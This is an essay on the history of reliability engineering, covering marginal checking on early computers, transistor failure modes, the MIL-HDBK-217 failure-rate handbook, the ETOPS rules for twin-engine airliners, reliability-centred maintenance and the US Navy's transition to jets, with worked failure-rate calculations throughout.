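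Derating, which means running a part well below its rated limits, carried over to transistors. A Navy study of nearly 30,000 failure reports from 1949 and 1950, which left out tubes, found that parts failed because designers ran them close to their maximum power or voltage. The second round of tests on the TX-0's transistors, after 10,000 hours, similarly found that they were reliable if designers kept within the power limits and gave the circuits adequate margins. Designers of transistor circuits later found that limiting power alone was not enough.

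### What became of marginal checking

A tube usually weakens gradually as its cathode gives off fewer electrons. The circuit keeps working until the tube's output falls below some threshold, and then the computer makes errors. In marginal checking, a technician changes a supply voltage while the computer runs a test program. A healthy circuit keeps working, but a circuit with a weak tube produces errors, and the technician can replace the tube before it causes errors in normal use.

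Daggett and Rich (1953), in *Diagnostic Programs and Marginal Checking in the Whirlwind I Computer*, describe the daily routine on a tube computer at MIT. The engineers had divided the machine into about 200 sections whose voltages they could vary separately. For each section they found the largest voltage change it could tolerate and set the daily test 10 per cent below that. If a section failed the test, they measured its new limit, recorded it and carried on. Once a week they repaired the sections whose limits had fallen dangerously low. In December 1952, for instance, one section's limit fell to the danger point of 12 volts, and replacing two tubes restored it.

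Taylor (1950), in *Marginal Checking as an Aid to Computer Reliability*, reports that half an hour of marginal checking a day made a 400-tube prototype 50 times more reliable. The computer for SAGE, the US air defence system, went further and ran the checks under program control (Astrahan and Walters, 1956, *Reliability of an Air Defense Computing System*). But marginal checking could not predict a sudden short circuit or broken connection, because neither gives gradual warning.

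IBM decided in 1957 to stop using tubes as the main circuitry in new machines (policy quoted in History of Information). That December, an IBM engineer concluded in *Marginal Inspection of Current Switching Mode Transistor Circuits* (Wheeler, 1957) that marginal checking would be entirely practical on fast transistor circuits. Wheeler also pointed out that the method moves failures into a maintenance period, when they do no harm, without reducing their number. The analysis used single circuits and a hypothetical machine, since no large computer of that speed existed yet.

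Wheeler was right that marginal checking would work on transistor machines, but they had much less gradual decline for it to detect. On the TX-0, it was most useful for detecting the ageing of about 100 vacuum tubes that still generated the timing pulses. IBM's service manual for the 1401, a transistor computer announced in 1959, said that preventive maintenance had become less important and that marginal checking was now used mainly to find faults. An engineer could vary the voltage to turn an occasional error into a constant one, which is easier to trace. The manual still called for a check every two or three months, mainly to keep the method usable for fault-finding. It warned that using its fault-finding techniques as preventive maintenance wasted service time and led engineers to replace parts unnecessarily.

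By the 1970s, designers at the Digital Equipment Corporation had largely given up marginal checking. *In the Beginning*, a chapter on the company's early circuits, mentions one exception, in which engineers altered the refresh timing of memory chips to expose faults. Chip makers still vary voltage and clock speed when they test new chips, but daily checking of computers in service has ended. Engineers changed the purpose of marginal checking on transistors and then dropped it, rather than keeping it after it stopped working, probably because they could see the time and parts that a needless check used up.

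### Failure mechanisms that transistors introduced

The switch to transistors made some of what engineers knew about tubes useless. They had learned that impurities could create a resistive layer at a tube's cathode, especially in computers, where tubes carried no current for long periods while their heaters stayed on. History of Information's *More Reliable Vacuum Tubes Designed for Digital Circuits are Produced* describes the purer materials that reduced the problem. Transistors have no hot cathode, so they didn't have this problem, but they could fail in ways that experience with tubes had not prepared engineers for.

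One problem was contamination at the surface of the silicon, where stray charged atoms can increase leakage or change how much the transistor amplifies. Manufacturers cover the surface with a layer of oxide, but charge can move within the oxide too. In the Texas Instruments programme, a study of these oxide layers led to layers that were about 100 times more stable under voltage and heat.

Static electricity became a hazard during handling. A person who walks across a carpet can pick up several thousand volts. The resulting spark seldom harms a vacuum tube, whose electrodes are fairly large pieces of metal with a vacuum between them. In a metal-oxide transistor, the control electrode sits on an insulating film so thin that about a hundred volts can pierce it. Manufacturers shipped some early devices with a metal spring or ring joining the leads to keep them at the same voltage. Assemblers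 removed the spring or ring only after soldering the transistor in place.

Second breakdown can destroy a power transistor operating within its power rating. If one spot gets slightly hotter than the rest, it carries more current, which heats it further. Above a certain voltage, the current can suddenly concentrate there and melt the device. Fewer and Tomlinson photographed a transistor destroyed by this kind of thermal runaway. An X-ray of it showed voids between the silicon chip and the metal base that should have carried the heat away. They also found that a test at rated power screened transistors well only if it used a higher voltage than usual. The same power can be safe at one voltage and dangerous at another, so a single power limit was no longer enough for derating.

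Radiation disabled Telstar 1, a communications satellite built by Bell Laboratories. It went into orbit on 10 July 1962, the day after a US nuclear explosion high above the Pacific had added large numbers of fast electrons to the radiation around the Earth. In November the satellite stopped responding to commands. Bell's engineers traced the fault to transistors in the command decoders. Radiation had ionised the gas inside the transistors' sealed cans, and the applied voltage had drawn charge onto the surface of the crystals. The engineers reproduced the effect in the laboratory and found that the transistors could recover with the voltage removed. They restored the satellite in early January 1963, but it failed for good in February.

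Tube equipment withstood ordinary static, and far more radiation than transistors could, though no rule required it to. That tolerance was an unstated protection, and its loss was hard to foresee from tests on tubes because testers had no need to measure a weakness that tubes did not have.

### The constant failure rate

Most reliability predictions rested on a simple assumption, which is that a part's chance of failing in the next hour does not depend on its age. If the failure rate is λ per hour, the probability that the part still works after t hours is

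R(t) = exp(−λt)

and its average life is 1/λ. Now take a system that needs all its parts and whose parts fail independently. The probability that it still works is the product of the probabilities for the parts:

R_system(t) = exp(−λ₁t) × exp(−λ₂t) × … = exp[−(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)t]

A designer can look up a failure rate for every part in a list and add the rates. The reciprocal of the sum is the mean time between failures of the whole system.

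A constant failure rate was a reasonable approximation for tube equipment. Henney and colleagues noted that a tube that can fail only through cathode wear becomes more likely to fail as it ages. But a tube that can fail for many unrelated reasons will probably follow the constant-rate law fairly closely. Repairs also leave equipment with parts of different ages, so early failures and wear-out overlap.

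Failure rates looked roughly constant partly because the data were poor. An article in Electronics Cooling lists accidents, repair mistakes, bad records of operating time and reports that mixed old equipment with new, which together made the rate look constant whether or not it was. By the early 1960s, some better records showed a different pattern. Peter and colleagues cite two 1961 studies in which the failure rates of electronic systems fell with age.

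Supporters of the constant rate accommodated such findings with the "bathtub curve", in which the failure rate falls while defective parts fail, stays level for most of the product's life and rises again as parts wear out. When semiconductor failure rates kept falling for thousands of hours, the telephone industry's standard extended the early period to 10,000 hours and the car industry's extended it to 100,000. Most cars never run for 100,000 hours, which is more than eleven years of continuous use, so the constant rate applied only to a stage of life that most cars would never reach.

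Modern models can include all three stages explicitly. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) gives the failure rate at age a as

h(a) = h₀ + h_I exp(−a/τ) + h_W (a/η)^(β−1)

The first term is the constant rate, the second represents early failures that die away, and the third represents wear, which increases with age when β is greater than 1. For semiconductors, a constant rate for sudden faults is only an approximation, and it holds only after the early failures have been removed.

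### MIL-HDBK-217

In 1961, the US Department of Defense published the first edition of MIL-HDBK-217, a handbook of failure rates for electronic parts. Its predecessor was a report by RCA, a major tube manufacturer. The handbook's rates came from fitting curves to records of past failures.

The December 1965 edition gave every integrated circuit the same failure rate, 0.4 failures per million hours. By that rule, a system with 1,000 circuits has a failure rate of 1,000 × 0.4 = 400 per million hours, so its mean time between failures is 1,000,000/400 = 2,500 hours. Its chance of running without a failure is exp(−24/2,500), or about 99 per cent, for 24 hours, and 3 per cent for a year. The rule gives the same results for simple and complicated circuits, whether they are in a cool office or a hot vehicle.

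Later editions multiplied a base failure rate by factors for temperature, quality, environment and so on. In 1969, when a draft of the next edition was circulating, an engineer named Codier called the procedure "a flimsy house of cards". He objected that it introduced new constants whose values nobody could determine.

The method's most famous failure involved memory chips. The 1973 edition made a chip's failure rate depend on its complexity. When engineers extended its formula from chips that stored about 4,000 bits to chips that stored about 64,000, it predicted a mean time between failures of 13 seconds, a failure rate roughly 700 million times the figure in the 1965 edition. More parts had meant more failures when each part was a separate tube with its own socket. But the thousands of transistors on a chip are made together in the same process, and manufacturers were improving that process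 as they put more transistors on each chip. The Department of Defense patched the handbook in 1979.

Predictions for ordinary equipment were also poor. These are some of the comparisons that Peter and colleagues collected:

| Equipment | Predicted hours between failures | Measured hours between failures | Measured ÷ predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft audio selector | 12,400 | 6,706 | 0.54 |
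| PW2000 jet engine control | 10,889 | 42,000 | 3.9 |
| PC server | 2,070 | 15,600 | 7.5 |
| Aircraft yaw damper | 4,600 | 55,993 | 12.2 |

Predictions for military systems erred in the other direction. In a 2013 survey by US Army analysts, the predicted time between failures was 1.2 to 218 times the actual time. Peter and colleagues work at a University of Maryland centre that developed a rival approach, so they are not neutral, and they sometimes overstate their case. For example, they write that office computers lasted a thousand times longer than predicted, but their own table gives ratios of about 8 and 12. Even so, the errors are large and go both ways, so no single correction could fix them.

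Errors this large probably came more from outdated rates and omitted failures than from the assumption of a constant rate, which critics mostly blame. A constant rate can be a tolerable average for a fleet of mixed ages if the rate itself is about right. The handbook's rates described parts that manufacturers had since improved or replaced, and according to Peter and colleagues, the handbook did not cover new devices for their first five to eight years. Summing the rates of individual parts also left out every failure that did not start in a part.

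### Physics of failure, and why the handbook survived

In the rival approach, physics of failure, an engineer asks how a particular part could fail, what stresses drive that process and how long it would take under the expected conditions. The Air Force's Rome Air Development Center, which later took over the handbook, co-sponsored the first symposium on the subject in 1962.

Solder joints illustrate the difference. They often crack because the materials they connect expand and shrink by different amounts each time the equipment warms and cools. The handbook's formulas include a factor for steady temperature but none for the number or size of temperature changes. A designer who wants a lower predicted failure rate will add cooling, which may do little for the solder. A physics-of-failure analysis estimates how many temperature cycles the joint can survive.

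This approach requires detailed information about materials, dimensions and conditions of use, and it is difficult to combine many mechanisms into one figure for a large system. Those who revised the handbook dismissed the early physics-based models as too complex. In the late 1980s, the handbook also left out better models for chips, because those models required data on manufacturing defects that companies kept secret.

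The handbook also lasted because military contracts often cited it. Contractors therefore had little freedom to use anything else, and other sources of failure rates gradually disappeared. A contractor who followed the handbook could produce the required number without studying how the equipment might fail. The Army analysts who found the 218-fold error concluded that developers still used it because they knew it, it seemed to apply to everything and it needed no special expertise. They added that vague contracts left government agencies exposed to its use. A bad prediction had few consequences for the person who made it, because the equipment's actual record came years later and often went to someone else. In marginal checking, by contrast, the people who did unnecessary checks also bore the consequences.

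### The defence of the handbook and its status in 2026

Denson (1998), in *The history of reliability prediction*, argues that engineers had used predictions successfully for five decades as one element of a wider reliability programme. A prediction can help engineers spot an overloaded part or compare two designs on the same basis before either is built, and it can help a buyer estimate how many spares to order. Defenders of the handbook do not expect it to forecast the life of a particular product, but even a rough common method has some value for these other purposes. A physics-based analysis of every part may also cost more than a small project can afford.

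The argument that the handbook helps compare designs is the easiest to test, because the predictions only need to put designs in roughly the right order. The Army survey found that they did not do this well enough to support comparisons between systems. However, the survey compared different kinds of equipment, so the handbook might still do better with two versions of the same circuit. The case for using it to decide how many spares to buy is weaker, because that depends on the actual number of failures.

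Official support for the handbook declined in the 1990s. According to the trade magazine VITA Technologies, the Department of Defense stopped updating it after a 1994 reform that favoured commercial standards, and an industry group began work on alternatives in 2004. General Motors banned the method in 1996, and by 2011 an Army regulation forbade any mention of it in requests for bids. A later Pentagon project set out to revise the handbook, and McLeish's *Enhancing MIL-HDBK-217 Reliability Predictions with Physics of Failure Methods* proposed adding physics-based models to it.

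The handbook nevertheless remains in force as guidance. The current text is based on the Department of Defense's *Reliability Prediction of Electronic Equipment* (1991), which has an instruction on its cover not to cite it as a requirement. According to a catalogue entry for the last update, NPFC's *Reliability Prediction of Electronic Equipment* (1995), that update is active, and a contractor need not comply with the handbook if it is cited as a requirement. US Military's *Reliability Prediction of Electronic Equipment* (2022), a one-page notice, revalidated the handbook, but no new edition has followed, so its failure rates are at least 31 years old as of 2026.

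MIL-HDBK-217 is a clear case of a method that stayed in use after it stopped working, although it may never have worked very well. Its arithmetic was sound, but adding up part failures made most sense when parts caused most failures, and that changed. In certain avionics systems, parts accounted for about half of all failures in 1971 and almost none by 1990. Even Denson, who defended the handbook, attributed only 22 per cent of electronic system failures to parts.

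### From parts to systems

Engineers learned details from component tests that they could not have learned from service records, such as the voids under the Texas Instruments transistor and the slight ageing of the transistors in the TX-0. But the tests did not cover bad connections, design mistakes or software.

Sums of part failure rates often have similar gaps. *FPGA-Based RoCEv2-RDMA Readout Electronics for the CTAO-LST Advanced Camera* (2025) calculates such a sum for a telescope camera that will be hard to repair, but excludes the connectors, the bare circuit board and the assembly of the parts onto it. The reasons are practical, because manufacturers rate connectors by how many times they can be plugged in and usually give no failure rate for a bare board. But a cracked joint can stop the camera, just as a failed chip can.

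Engineers on the Whirlwind computer installed an electronic switch that contained eight flip-flops, circuits that each store one bit. The flip-flops were a new design that had passed exhaustive bench tests, but marginal checking in the computer showed that they had little margin, and the switch failed several times within a week. The engineers replaced them with an improved design that had wide margins in the computer. The new flip-flops had run for about six months without a failure when Daggett and Rich described them.

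## Service records: engines, maintenance and naval pilots from piston to jet

Airlines and air forces count flight hours, engine failures and crashes, so their records include the effects of careless repairs, bad weather and pilot errors, which bench tests leave out. When jets replaced piston engines, US regulators limited how far from an airport a twin-engined airliner could fly, airlines overhauled engines after a fixed number of hours, and the US Navy let pilots move to new aircraft with little formal instruction. All these practices had developed around piston engines, and they can be followed into the jet age through service records.

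### The 60-minute rule

In 1953 US regulators barred airliners with fewer than four engines from flying more than 60 minutes from a suitable airport, measured at the speed the aircraft could hold with one engine out. *Engines Turn or Passengers Swim* (DeSantis, 2013), a legal history of the rule, attributes it to the unreliability of piston engines. In 1952 these engines each failed about once every 4,000 hours. The four-engined Boeing Stratocruiser lost engines so often that people called it "the Boeing trimotor".

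A short calculation gives the risk for a twin. Suppose each engine fails λ times per hour on average and the longest diversion to an airport takes T hours. In any hour of flight, the chance that one of the two engines fails is about 2λ. The remaining engine then has to run for up to T hours, and the chance that it fails in that time is about λT. The aircraft therefore loses both engines about

2λ × λT = 2λ²T

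times per flight hour. With λ = 1/4,000 and T = 1, that is one double failure in 8 million flight hours. A fleet of 200 aircraft, each flying 2,500 hours a year, could expect one every sixteen years.

DeSantis takes these figures from papers that Boeing managers wrote in the 1980s, when the company wanted the rule relaxed. The calculation treats every hour as if the aircraft were at its farthest from an airport, which overstates the risk. It also assumes that the engines fail independently and that the remaining engine is no more likely to fail when it works harder. Both assumptions could understate the risk.

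More powerful piston engines also failed more often, according to AOPA's *Extended Range Twin Engine Operation*, which summarises a 1990 Boeing paper. A 3,500-horsepower engine had nearly nine times the failure risk of a 1,000-horsepower one. A designer who needed 6,000 horsepower was therefore better off with four 1,500-horsepower engines than with two 3,000-horsepower ones. Between 1946 and 1952, the rate of engine-related accidents was 1.86 times as high for twin-engined airliners as for four-engined ones.

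Boeing's review of thirty years of jet service found that jet engines were about ten times as reliable as the large piston engines of the 1950s, and that bigger jet engines failed no more often than smaller ones. Aircraft makers could therefore build a large airliner with two powerful engines without each engine being more likely to fail. But for years the rule hardly affected airlines, because twin-engine airliners did not have the range to cross oceans anyway.

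### How regulators relaxed it

The FAA first exempted three-engined jets from its limit on flying time from an airport in 1964, as the Boeing 727 entered service. It reasoned that turbine engines were dependable and that a three-engined aircraft still has two engines after losing one. In 1977 it let twin-engined aircraft fly up to 75 minutes from an airport over the Caribbean, where airports are plentiful and the weather is mild. Many other countries already followed a more permissive guideline from the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency. DeSantis estimates that the guideline allowed about twice the distance of the American rule. Airlines had been flying twin-engined Airbus A300s across the North Atlantic and the Indian Ocean under it since 1976.

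Boeing asked for a change in 1980, while it was developing the twin-engined 767. FAA head Lynn Helms replied that it would be "a cold day in hell" before twins flew long routes over water. In 1983 Helms explained that engine reliability was not the chief issue. An engine failure could force the aircraft down to between 7,000 and 21,000 feet, where icing is worst. The remaining engine would then have to keep the aircraft flying while also powering its electrical and hydraulic systems and its ice protection, which usually uses hot air from the engine.

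Helms had identified a protection that the 60-minute rule provided without stating it. The rule counted engines because engines failed, but extra engines were also spare sources of electricity, hydraulic power and hot air. A regulator who looked only at engine failure rates would have given up those spares without noticing.

Boeing responded by giving the 767 a fourth electrical generator, driven by a hydraulic motor. The aircraft already had one on each engine and one on the auxiliary power unit, a small turbine in the tail. The company also proposed equipment that could suppress a cargo fire for the length of the longest diversion. Helms reportedly changed his mind because of these additions before leaving the FAA in January 1984.

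On 1 February 1985 a TWA 767 flew from Boston to Paris on a route that took it up to 75 minutes from an airport. The FAA began approving 120-minute diversions that June and 180-minute diversions in December 1988. The scheme became known as ETOPS, originally short for "extended-range operations with twins" and now for "extended operations". An airline needs approval both for its combination of aircraft and engine and for its own maintenance and flight planning.

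The main test of an engine is its rate of in-flight shutdowns. FAA (2007) sets out and explains the current rule, which allows up to 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours for two-hour diversions, 0.02 for three-hour diversions and 0.01 for anything longer. The results of putting these limits into the formula are below, with the piston twin for comparison. The last row uses a diversion of five and a half hours, for which the FAA approved the Boeing 787's engines in 2011.

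| Case | Shutdown or failure rate per engine | Longest diversion | Flight hours per independent double failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piston twin, 1950s | 1 in 4,000 hours | 1 hour | 8 million |
| 120-minute approval | 1 in 20,000 hours | 2 hours | 100 million |
| 180-minute approval | 1 in 50,000 hours | 3 hours | About 417 million |
| 330-minute approval | 1 in 100,000 hours | 5.5 hours | About 909 million |

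The longest diversion tripled between the piston twin and the 180-minute approval, but the calculated risk fell about fiftyfold because the engine failure rate dropped and the formula squares that rate.

Service records could support only part of this calculation. The FAA normally wanted 250,000 engine-hours of experience before it assessed a new combination of aircraft and engine. An engine at the three-hour limit would shut down about five times in that period, which is enough for a rough estimate of the rate. If regulators had relied on the count alone, an engine with twice the permitted shutdown rate would still have had about one chance in fifteen of passing, which is one reason to investigate the cause of each shutdown as well. But for a twin-engine aircraft, 250,000 engine-hours are only 125,000 flight hours. The calculated interval between independent double failures is more than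 3,000 times as long, so no airline could check it by waiting for them to happen.

Early experience with extended flights was mixed. From May 1985 to December 1986, Boeing logged 25 incidents in about 13,000 extended 767 flights, six of them more than an hour from an airport. An FAA official admitted being a little surprised by the number of engine problems in the first six months. In three cases, maintenance faults had left an engine short of oil.

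Researchers at MIT reviewed the scheme for the FAA in 1987 and found no clear statement of how anyone was assessing the risk. According to DeSantis, they also objected that the limits assumed still air, when a strong headwind could lengthen a diversion by 20 per cent or more, longer than some fire equipment would last. They also pointed out that the FAA did not require airlines to practise a long diversion on one engine, although those that had tried it found problems to fix. The agency at first refused to release the report to the pilots' union.

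Sprogis (1990), in *Continuing the Etops Debate A Philosophy of Safety Overview*, objected to letting a statistical record replace a spare engine. If the new engines were so good, Sprogis asked, why not fit three or four of them and have both reliability and a spare? Part of the answer was fuel, since TWA's 767 burned about 7,000 pounds an hour less than the three-engined aircraft that usually flew the route. More engines also make it more likely that one will burst and damage the rest of the aircraft. A NASA study, which Boeing used in its 1990 paper, attributed 55 of 513 jet accidents to engines, and 41 of those involved such a burst. Still, the question was fair, because the regulator had allowed much of the gain in engine reliability to go toward longer routes and lower costs rather than added safety.

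### When both engines stop for the same reason

On 23 July 1983, an Air Canada 767 took off with half the fuel it needed because the crew had converted units incorrectly. Both engines stopped, and the captain, an experienced glider pilot, landed at a former air base. A month later, a United Airlines crew flying a 767 in a thunderstorm shut down both engines because they were overheating, and lost about 4,900 feet before restarting them. Multiplying the two engines' failure rates would not have predicted either event.

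Suppose that one shutdown in a thousand (an invented figure) has a cause that also stops the other engine. At the highest shutdown rate allowed for three-hour diversions, a twin-engine aircraft has one shutdown every 25,000 flight hours. It would then lose both engines to a shared cause once every 25 million flight hours, about 17 times as often as through independent failures.

Boeing also estimated that common-cause engine failures posed a greater risk than independent ones. AOPA reports that the company put the chance of an accident from a common-cause loss of all engines at about three in 100 million, and from independent failures on the remote part of a flight at one in 100 million or less. In the first thirty years of jet airliners, independent failures of several engines led to only two accidents, both involving four-engined aircraft.

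Much of the extended-operations rules therefore deals with shared causes of failure, of which maintenance is the most important. The FAA had recorded ten multiple-engine failures due to maintenance errors since 1982. A mechanic who leaves out a seal on one engine may well leave it out on the other. Airlines must plan routine work so that nobody services the same critical system on both engines during one visit. When they can't avoid this, they must have procedures to prevent the same mistake on both engines, and someone must verify the work before an extended flight.

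Spreading the work out is a form of diversity. The two engines are still identical, but their recent maintenance histories differ, so a bad repair is less likely to affect both. This practice deliberately recreates some of the variation that had protected analog reactors.

Weather and fuel can also affect every engine. Moisture that collects in an engine's pressure-sensing lines on the ground can freeze on a long flight at high altitude, so a new type can be approved without prior service only after test flights that follow repeated exposure to humid conditions. The 2007 rule added a low-fuel warning, given while the aircraft can still reach an airport. The FAA had in mind the Air Canada flight and another twin, which landed without power in the eastern Atlantic in 2001 after its crew failed to recognise a fuel leak.

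Extra engines had never protected an airliner against fire or loss of cabin pressure, so some of the new protections also made sense for aircraft with three or four engines. A pilot experienced in extended flights recalled flying four-engined DC-8s to Hawaii for years with no way to detect or put out a cargo fire. Boeing studied a modern four-engined aircraft on a 16-hour route and found that if it lost cabin pressure between roughly 7 and 12.5 hours into the flight, it would have to descend to 10,000 feet, where it would burn too much fuel to reach its destination or return to its starting point. The 2007 rule therefore applied some of the requirements for twins to passenger aircraft with more engines, mainly on routes more than three hours from an airport. Operators of these aircraft protested that decades of safe flying made this unnecessary, and the FAA exempted them from the special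 engine maintenance.

Before 1985 the FAA thought 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours was the best the industry could do. By 2007 the rate was 0.01 or lower. In the FAA's *Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee; Air Carrier Operations Issues* (2000), the group that drafted the new rule credits the success of extended operations chiefly to careful specification and close monitoring. That is plausible, but the group included the manufacturers and airlines whose work it praised, and those companies had other reasons to reduce shutdowns. Airline staff at a 1991 seminar put the average cost of one shutdown at $850,000, more than an aircraft earned in profit in a typical year. Airlines also adopted the new maintenance methods on aircraft that did not need approval for extended operations, which was good for safety but left few fleets without the methods for comparison. The best evidence for the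 methods comes from United Airlines, which reported far fewer shutdowns after applying them to its four-engined 747s.

The 60-minute rule remained useful even after its stated reason had weakened by the early 1960s, when jets had shown their reliability, so it is a poor example of an outdated practice. If the FAA had repealed it for twins then, as it did for three-engined jets, airlines might have flown twins across oceans without the extra generator or the longer-lasting fire protection. The delay gave regulators time to identify the other risks the rule had limited.

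### Overhaul at fixed intervals

Airlines had long taken engines apart and rebuilt them after a set number of hours, on the theory that replacing parts before they wore out would prevent failures. They did the same with jets. In 1958 the FAA required airlines to overhaul turbine engines at least every 1,000 hours. By 1968 the limit was 8,000 hours.

The old limit was hard to question because, as long as every airline overhauled its engines at 1,000 hours, nobody could observe how an engine behaved at 1,500. Airlines had to extend the limit in steps, a process engineers call age exploration. An airline would get permission for a somewhat longer interval, run some engines to the new limit, and check whether they failed more often or showed more wear. If they did not, it could ask for a further extension.

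United Airlines had the computers and records to do it for many kinds of parts. In 1974, according to AVweb's *The Savvy Aviator #47*, the US Department of Defense commissioned the airline to describe how the industry planned its maintenance. The result was *Reliability-Centered Maintenance* (1978), by F. Stanley Nowlan and Howard Heap.

Nowlan and Heap plotted how the chance of failure changes with a part's age among parts that have survived to that age. They found six patterns, which Reliable's *The Six Failure Patterns* sets out:

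- The failure rate follows the bathtub curve.
- It stays level and then rises at a definite age.
- It rises slowly throughout, with no definite age of wear-out.
- It is low in new parts, rises quickly and then stays level.
- It is the same at every age.
- It is high in new parts, then falls and stays level.

An age limit can prevent failures only where a part's failure rate rises later in its life, as in the first three patterns. Nowlan and Heap found that wear with age was not the main cause of failure for most aircraft parts outside the structure, so a fixed limit would have helped little with most of them.

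Overhauling parts of the last kind can make failures more frequent. A hypothetical part fails at a rate of 5 per 10,000 hours during its first 100 hours and 1 per 10,000 hours after that. If mechanics replace it only when it fails, it will fail about 0.10 times per 1,000 hours in the long run. If they replace it every 1,000 hours, each new part brings another risky first 100 hours, and the rate rises by 40 per cent, to about 0.14.

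Nowlan and Heap proposed starting with the consequences of a failure and then asking whether any scheduled task would help. They recognised four kinds of task. Mechanics can inspect a part and repair it only if they find signs of coming failure. They can rework it at a set age, or discard it at a set age. They can also test rarely used equipment, such as a backup, for failures nobody has noticed. A task belongs in the programme only if it reduces failures and is worth its cost. Inspection for early signs of failure was the main replacement for the fixed overhaul, and AVweb credits this change with huge savings and better reliability in civil aviation.

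The airlines gave up needless overhauls much sooner than military contractors gave up the failure-rate handbook for electronics. The people who ordered the unnecessary overhauls also paid for them, as with marginal checking on early computers. Nowlan and Heap's employer benefited from cheaper maintenance, but it also risked losing aircraft if its conclusions were wrong, and it based them on parts it had run itself.

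Age limits remained in use. The finding about wear did not cover aircraft structures, and the metal fatigue that destroyed the Comets does get worse with every flight. When Boeing's Dick Taylor argued for extended flights by twin-engine aircraft in 1983, the proposals included replacing certain parts at fixed intervals before they could fail. The resulting programme relies heavily on monitoring engine condition. Airlines track each engine's oil consumption, for example, and by 1992 Pan Am's mechanics had been plugging a laptop into the engines before an ocean crossing and comparing the readings with earlier ones. Mechanics can detect a coming failure from a slow change in these measurements, long before the engine reaches any age limit.

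### Naval pilots and their squadrons

Jets made airline flying safer from early on. One expert had forecast 10,000 crash deaths a year by 2000, assuming that traffic would grow while the accident rate stayed the same, but the rate fell. Airline pilots found jets easier to handle in some respects, since a pilot who had to abandon a landing could add power with one movement of a lever.

The US Navy's move to jets went far worse. In *The U.S. Navy's Transition to Jets*, Rubel (2010), a retired naval aviator, reports that the Navy and Marine Corps lost almost 12,000 aircraft and more than 8,500 aircrew between 1949 and 1988. In 1954 alone they lost 776 aircraft and 535 people, and the accident rate was well above 50 per 100,000 flight hours, compared with a normal rate of one or less when Rubel wrote. He dates the end of the transition to the late 1980s, when the Navy's accident rate fell to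 the Air Force's level.

These totals include helicopters, trainers and patrol aircraft as well as jet fighters, so they do not show the losses from jets alone. Rubel also reports that 1,106 of the 1,261 F-8 Crusader fighters built were "involved in mishaps", and writes as if all 1,106 were destroyed. Some aircraft can be repaired after a mishap, so the number lost was probably lower.

Rubel's explanation is that the Navy's habits changed more than a decade after the technology did. Piston-engined aircraft worked in much the same way and landed at similar speeds, so a pilot could switch types with a few tips from an instructor. The Navy valued self-reliance and had few written procedures. Jets were faster, more complicated and harder to control, and they burned fuel so quickly that a delay in landing could be fatal. The similarity of piston aircraft had been an unstated protection because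 it made informal training good enough.

In 1950, during the Korean War, a carrier group's staff tried to transfer 64 Panther jets from a departing carrier to its replacement. The staff had not properly allowed for how briefly the jets could stay in the air. The weather was bad, the decks were pitching and there was no airfield ashore to use instead. The pilots had to land before their fuel ran out, and many of the aircraft broke up on the decks.

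Experience with piston aircraft could even be a handicap. Rubel saw this much later, when the Navy replaced a piston-engined submarine hunter with a jet. The more senior pilots had the most trouble, and some quit, crashed or failed their flight checks. Rubel thought pilots found it harder to give up old skills than to learn new ones, because the old skills had made them good aviators.

Jets required an almost completely different technique for landing on a carrier. The pilot of a piston aircraft cut the engine when an officer on the deck gave the signal, but a jet pilot had to land with the power on (Hone, Friedman and Mandeles, *The Development of the Angled-Deck Aircraft Carrier*, 2011). Early jet engines were slow to respond to the throttle, so a pilot who had cut the power and then missed the arresting wires had little chance of climbing away. On a straight deck, other aircraft might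 be parked ahead. The Navy eventually angled the landing area to one side so that a pilot who missed the wires could take off again.

A critical 1953 report by James Flatley, a war hero, also led the Navy to introduce new procedures and a more structured training programme. New pilots went to special squadrons to learn the aircraft they would fly in the fleet, and each squadron got a trained safety officer. In 1961 *Naval Aviation News* was still reassuring readers that standard procedures would not stop pilots from thinking for themselves.

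It is impossible to tell from these records how much of the fall in accidents came from better training, because the angled deck and larger carriers arrived in the same period and the aircraft changed too. Twenty-two naval fighters first flew between 1945 and 1959, compared with five in the next 46 years, and the Navy ordered some of them in quantity before testing was complete. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the Navy had been more cautious in the early years, when it tried aircraft with both a piston engine and a jet. Squadrons were also learning to fly at night, in bad weather and with nuclear weapons, which would have been dangerous in any aircraft.

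The Air Force is the closest thing to a control group. It adopted jets in the same years, its accidents also rose at first, and it set up a safety directorate of 525 people when the Navy's equivalent had 25. Its accident rate fell sooner, which supports Rubel's view that organisation mattered. But Air Force pilots landed on runways rather than carriers, which may also explain some of the difference. The Navy did not catch up until decades after Flatley's reforms, around the time large numbers of the F/A-18, which was much easier to fly, reached the fleet. That timing suggests the design of the aircraft mattered at least as much as the training.

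Rubel also remarks that naval flying was almost as dangerous before the Second World War as in the early jet years. If so, jets prolonged an old problem more than they created a new one. Accident rates by aircraft type, for piston and jet squadrons flying the same missions from the same ships, would help to separate these explanations, but Rubel does not give them.

### Why the evidence arrives late

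A service record is most useful for events that happen often to many similar machines, but a new technology starts with a small fleet. According to the *RCM Guidebook*, Nowlan and Heap worked with large fleets of nearly identical aircraft and excellent repair records of a kind that few companies outside aerospace keep.

In the FAA's example, a hundred twin-engine aircraft, each flying ten hours a day, accumulate 730,000 engine-hours in a year. They can have seven shutdowns and still meet the strictest limit of 0.01 per 1,000 hours. Ten such aircraft accumulate only 73,000 hours, so a single shutdown raises their rate to 0.014, and because the rate is a 12-month average, it stays above the limit for a year. The FAA therefore does not withdraw an airline's approval for a high rate alone. At ten hours a day, the larger fleet would reach 250,000 engine-hours in about four months and the smaller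 one in nearly three and a half years.

The Airbus A320 shows how misleading an early shutdown rate can be. One of its engine types had only two shutdowns in its first two years. But after four months in service its rate was 0.14 per 1,000 engine-hours, seven times the limit for three-hour diversions, and it seemed to take sixteen months to become reliable. The engine had probably been reliable from the start, and the rate fell mainly because the fleet grew and the first shutdown dropped out of the 12-month average.

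The rate also depends on what counts as a failure. The FAA does not count a shutdown when an engine keeps running but stops responding properly to the throttle, even if it gives too little thrust to be useful for the rest of the flight. But it does count one when the pilot briefly turns the engine off and on again to fix a problem, even if the engine then works perfectly.

A service record may contain no examples of the worst accidents. DeSantis concluded in 2013 that, in millions of extended flights, none had been lost to a danger the rules were meant to address. That is a strong record, but a million flights without a loss are still compatible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, with a true rate of up to three losses per million.

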